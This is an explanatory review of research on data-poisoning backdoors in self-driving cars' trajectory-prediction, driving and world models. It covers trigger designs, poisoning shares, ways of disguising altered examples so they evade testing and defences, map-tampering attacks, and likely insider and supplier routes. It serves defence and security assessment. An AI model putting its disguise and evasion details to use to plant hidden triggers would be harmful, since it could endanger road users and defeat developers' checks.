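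Simple triggers worked poorly. When the trigger was just a car in a certain position, cars often appeared there in normal traffic too, and the model could not distinguish them from the trigger. With 30% of the data altered, it learned the false forecast, but its average displacement error (ADE) in normal traffic rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. A car braking at a random position worked even worse as a trigger, raising the error in normal traffic above 5 metres.

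Combining the position with the braking was much more effective, even when the braking car was behind the vehicle whose forecast changed. Drivers have little reason to react to a car braking behind them, so the model had learned a link that makes no sense in traffic. With 5% of the data altered (about 1,600 examples), the trigger raised the error from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres for the planted braking and 4.6 metres for the planted curve. Without the trigger, the error rose by less than a metre.

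### Disguising the altered examples

A false path that leaves the road can reveal the tampering. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) therefore also bent the lanes in the altered examples so that the false path followed the road. The trigger was a small, drivable change to the past movement of the car nearest the self-driving car. The false path might show that car turning towards the self-driving car.

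The attacks altered 5% of the training data in nuScenes and in Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. Each was designed on one model and used against another, so the attacker needed the training data but no knowledge of the target model. An attack counted as successful if the target model's error was more than 1 metre larger than that of a model trained on clean data. The table gives the most successful attack on each model.

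| Model attacked | Normal ADE, clean training | Normal ADE, altered training | ADE with the trigger | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT (Argoverse) | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91% |
| TNT (Argoverse) | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 91% |
| LaneGCN (Argoverse) | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 89% |
| MMTransformer (Argoverse) | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 80% |
| LaPred (nuScenes) | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 77% |
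| PGP (nuScenes) | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 74% |

The attack was hard to notice in HiVT and PGP, but it more than doubled MMTransformer's normal error, which any competent developer with a clean version for comparison would notice. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' description of the attack as unnoticeable is therefore only partly true.

An attacker with access to only half the training data still succeeded against HiVT 86% of the time, down from 91% with access to all of it. The attack became easier to notice, though, because the share of normal forecasts that stayed within half a metre of their usual error fell from 95% to 83%.

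### Why accuracy scores did not reveal the change

Testing cannot reveal a backdoor if no scene in the test set contains the trigger. Adding a few scenes with the trigger would hardly help, because they would barely change the average error.

A backdoor can be even harder to detect when the metric scores only the best of several predicted paths, as minADE does. Messaoud and colleagues point out that minADE in normal traffic stays the same if the backdoor changes only the other paths, which the planner may still use.

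The test data may also come from the same corrupted source as the training data. The false futures then count as correct answers, so a model that has learned the backdoor scores better for reproducing them.

A small rise in the normal error could still be a warning. HiVT's rose by 14%, which is a lot when developers are trying to improve the model by a few per cent. But they can notice a rise only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data. If the data were corrupt from the start, an error of 0.75 metres would look like HiVT's ordinary performance.

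### Looking for altered examples

Checking for paths that leave the road detected the curve backdoor but not the braking one. When Messaoud and colleagues planted the curve in 10% of the data, the share of such paths rose from 5% to 9%. Planted braking caused no increase, because a car that slows down stays in its lane.

Hiding three quarters of the other road users during training was a more useful defence. It raised the normal error by only about 10 centimetres. The model barely learned the backdoor when 10% of the data was altered, though it still learned it at 30%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would alter the smaller share, so this defence deserves more testing.

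Messaoud and colleagues also sorted about 9,000 examples into groups with similar futures, so that a person could inspect a few from each group. They calculated that fewer than 200 inspections would give a 99% chance of including a planted example, even if only 5% were planted. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 90 examples chosen at random would do as well:

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99

Recognising a planted example is harder, since a single braking car looks normal. Sorting the paths could help by putting many suspiciously similar ones side by side.

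Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried a defence that adds noise during training and limits how much an unusual example can change the model. It reduced the attack's success rate against HiVT only from 91% to 89%. The altered examples were realistic enough that the training process did not treat them as unusual.

### Later experiments on complete driving models

Both 2023 studies measured forecasts, not driving. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a closed-loop simulator to test models that choose the steering and throttle directly. The models learned from recorded drives, 10% of which contained the attack. In one version of the attack, the model turned sharply left when two cars passed it at the same time, one on each side.

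On easy routes, that model reached its destination in all 100 drives without the trigger and in none of the 100 drives with it. On hard routes without the trigger, it failed in 33% of drives, compared with 18% for a clean model. The first versions reacted even when only one car passed. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding examples of similar traffic in which the model drove correctly, which made the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident.

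Smoothing the recorded paths reduced the failure rate for the planted sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the planted sudden left turn still caused a failure every time. Limiting the influence of unusual examples did not prevent any failures.

These results are good evidence that a backdoor can survive in a model that controls a car, but weaker evidence about production software, because the simulator gave the model a clean description of the traffic instead of raw sensor data.

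In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts what the car's front camera will see next. In some nuScenes training clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow to the early frames but not the later ones, so the model learned that the rider would vanish. A second model, trained only on clean data, used these predictions to choose the car's path.

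| Share of clips altered | Rider missing from the whole prediction | Car continues when it should slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 18% |
| 2.5% | 86% | 84% |
| 5% | 93% | 90% |

Scores in normal traffic did not get worse. The experiment extends the 2023 results to a newer design and a smaller share of altered data. But Shuai and colleagues tested only one open-source system, one trigger and one camera, and did not let the car drive the path it chose.

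The control tests also suggest a way to detect the backdoor. A rider in blue vanished from 34% of the predictions and a yellow bicycle from 40%, so an engineer who did not know about the yellow rider might still find the problem by checking whether ordinary cyclists disappear.

### Altered maps

A false map can mislead a forecasting model even if its training data was clean. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues assumed that an attacker had broken into the server from which cars download their maps. The attacker then made changes to the maps that were too small for a person to notice.

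How the program altered the map depended on how the model stores it. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use an image of the road, so the program slightly changed the brightness of its pixels or switched up to 50 of them on or off. PGP and LaPred use a list of points along each lane, which the program moved by up to 1 metre. In both cases, it kept the changes that made the forecast worse. With one altered map, a model forecast that a car would change lanes when it actually went straight.

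On nuScenes, the attacks raised LaPred's ADE by 29% and PGP's error at the end of the forecast by 110%, the smallest and largest increases, averaged over attacks with and without knowledge of the model. Attacks without that knowledge raised the ADE of the two image-based models by only 16% on average.

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on ten scenes. For image maps, a filter that removed details smaller than 3 by 3 pixels reduced the error of Trajectron++ under attack from 2.05 to 1.32 metres, close to its normal 1.31. For maps made of points, smoothing each lane was less effective, reducing PGP's error under attack from 1.35 to 1.12 metres, compared with a normal 0.80. Neither test included an attacker who knew about the defence and could work around it, for example by shifting a whole lane smoothly.

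The experiment probably overstates what a map attacker could do. The program calculated a separate alteration to the map for each vehicle at each moment, using the recording of where that vehicle went next. A real attacker would have to alter the map before knowing which cars would pass, and the same alteration would have to work for many of them.

Software can easily find a map change that a person cannot see. Roads rarely move, so a developer could compare each new map with the previous version and ask someone to explain every difference. This would catch accidental deletions and changes an attacker made after the map was approved, but it would not help if the attacker was the person who approved the changes.

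### Where a developer's data come from

The people who could corrupt a forecast vary with the material. The entries below are plausible routes, not known attacks.

| Material | Who handles it | Possible corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from cars | Test drivers, data engineers, outside fleets | Staged traffic, or edited object histories |
| Labels | Labelling companies, automatic labelling software | False positions, types or identities |
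| Simulated traffic | Simulation engineers, suppliers of world models | Simulated drivers who react wrongly to a trigger |
| Pretrained models | Outside suppliers | A backdoor planted before delivery |
| Maps | Mapping staff, administrators of map servers | Moved or missing lanes |
| Software updates | Release engineers | A replaced model or map |

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set from 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, over 5.6 million miles. They chose 59.8 million half-minute segments and applied "simple filtering and deduplication" to keep the data valid, interesting and diverse. This filtering may remove broken recordings, but a realistic planted example could pass it, because the example would be valid and an attacker would make it interesting.

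Baniodeh and colleagues do not say who could edit the recordings or how Waymo would detect a change. Their paper is about model size, so this omission is weak evidence about Waymo's security.

Outside companies take part at several points. Around 2020, Waymo had a multiyear contract with the transport company Transdev for test drivers, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Sees Human Drivers in Autonomous Cars for Foreseeable Future*. Jalopnik's *Uber Wants To Turn Its Drivers' Cars Into AI-Training Data Gatherers* describes a plan to put sensors on Uber drivers' own cars and supply the recordings to robotaxi developers. A developer that bought the recordings would have to trust data from cars it did not own, driven by people it did not know.

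Training data can also be corrupted at labelling companies. One of them, TELUS Digital, says in a 2026 press release that it produces more than 2 billion labels a year and has a workforce of over a million people. It advises customers to look for security certifications such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and TISAX. These are useful evidence that a company controls access to its customers' data, but not that the labels are correct or that no authorised worker has planted a pattern in them.

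In one job advertisement, Waymo seeks staff for a labelling team whose data it uses both to improve and to evaluate its driving software. Someone who corrupted that team's tools could therefore affect the training and the test together. Another advertisement includes work on software that finds faulty labels in existing data. The software should catch careless mistakes, but the advertisement does not mention deliberate ones.

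### Whether an attacker could reach the data

The main objection to these experiments is that an outsider cannot edit a private fleet's recordings, such as Waymo's, even though anyone can download a public dataset like nuScenes. Altering a public research dataset would mostly affect academic models, and Waymo licenses its own open dataset only for non-commercial use. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of the field, found no known incident of poisoning against self-driving cars. This is some reassurance, although a successful backdoor could stay hidden for years.

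An outsider could try to corrupt the recordings by driving misleadingly near the company's cars, but corrupting five per cent of the data, the share used in the experiments, would be impractical. Five per cent of Waymo's 447,000 hours is about 22,000 hours, which would take one person 11 years of driving beside its cars for 2,000 hours a year.

The objection is much weaker for small datasets. Developers often train a model on a huge general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. Shuai and colleagues planted their backdoor during fine-tuning on 28,130 clips, and 2.5% of those is about 700. If a developer builds a dataset of rare situations, such as cars braking oddly, a few hundred staged events might be a noticeable share of it. The experiments do not show whether a large production model would learn a backdoor from so few examples.

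Federated learning, in which many cars train a shared model using data that stay on board, would also let outsiders tamper with training. An attacker might need to control only some of the participating cars. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a backdoor designed for path prediction in this setting. The risk applies only to developers who train their models this way.

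Insiders and suppliers are more realistic attackers, and UN Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to consider both. An engineer with permission to edit stored object histories could alter thousands of examples with a short program. Replacing the finished model might be simpler, but a hash check could detect the replacement, while a model trained on altered data would pass the check. Poisoning is therefore most attractive to an insider who wants to avoid being identified.

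Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works for a labelling company, and point out that Scale AI labelled nuScenes. That is a reasonable way to corrupt a dataset people label by hand, but it is less convincing for Waymo's large training set, which contains 373 billion "agents", apparently counting the same road users many times. Labelling them at TELUS Digital's annual rate would take more than 180 years, so software must have produced nearly all of the object histories. A hostile labeller would have to corrupt the detection software's own training data and hope that the error carried through to the forecasts. Chen and colleagues' attack also changed the car's recorded steering and braking, which a labeller would not normally have permission to edit.

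A malicious supplier of pretrained models can attack a developer without access to the developer's data. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor in a world model before a customer receives it, and who controls nothing else. The customer may not be able to afford to train a replacement from scratch. This is probably the easiest way to attack a small company that builds on someone else's model. A large developer that trains its own models is less exposed, unless it buys models for simulation or labelling.

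Records of where each training example came from would not be enough to reveal a backdoor. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled machines, recommends combining such records with integrity checks, searches for triggers and comparisons between models. The data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 could accommodate all of these, although they focus on gaps and errors in the data. To check a forecasting model, a developer could train one version with a supplier's data and another without it, run both on the same millions of recorded scenes, and inspect the scenes where their forecasts differ most. This would expose a backdoor only if something like its trigger occurred in those scenes, so the developer would also need to simulate unusual manoeuvres by nearby cars.
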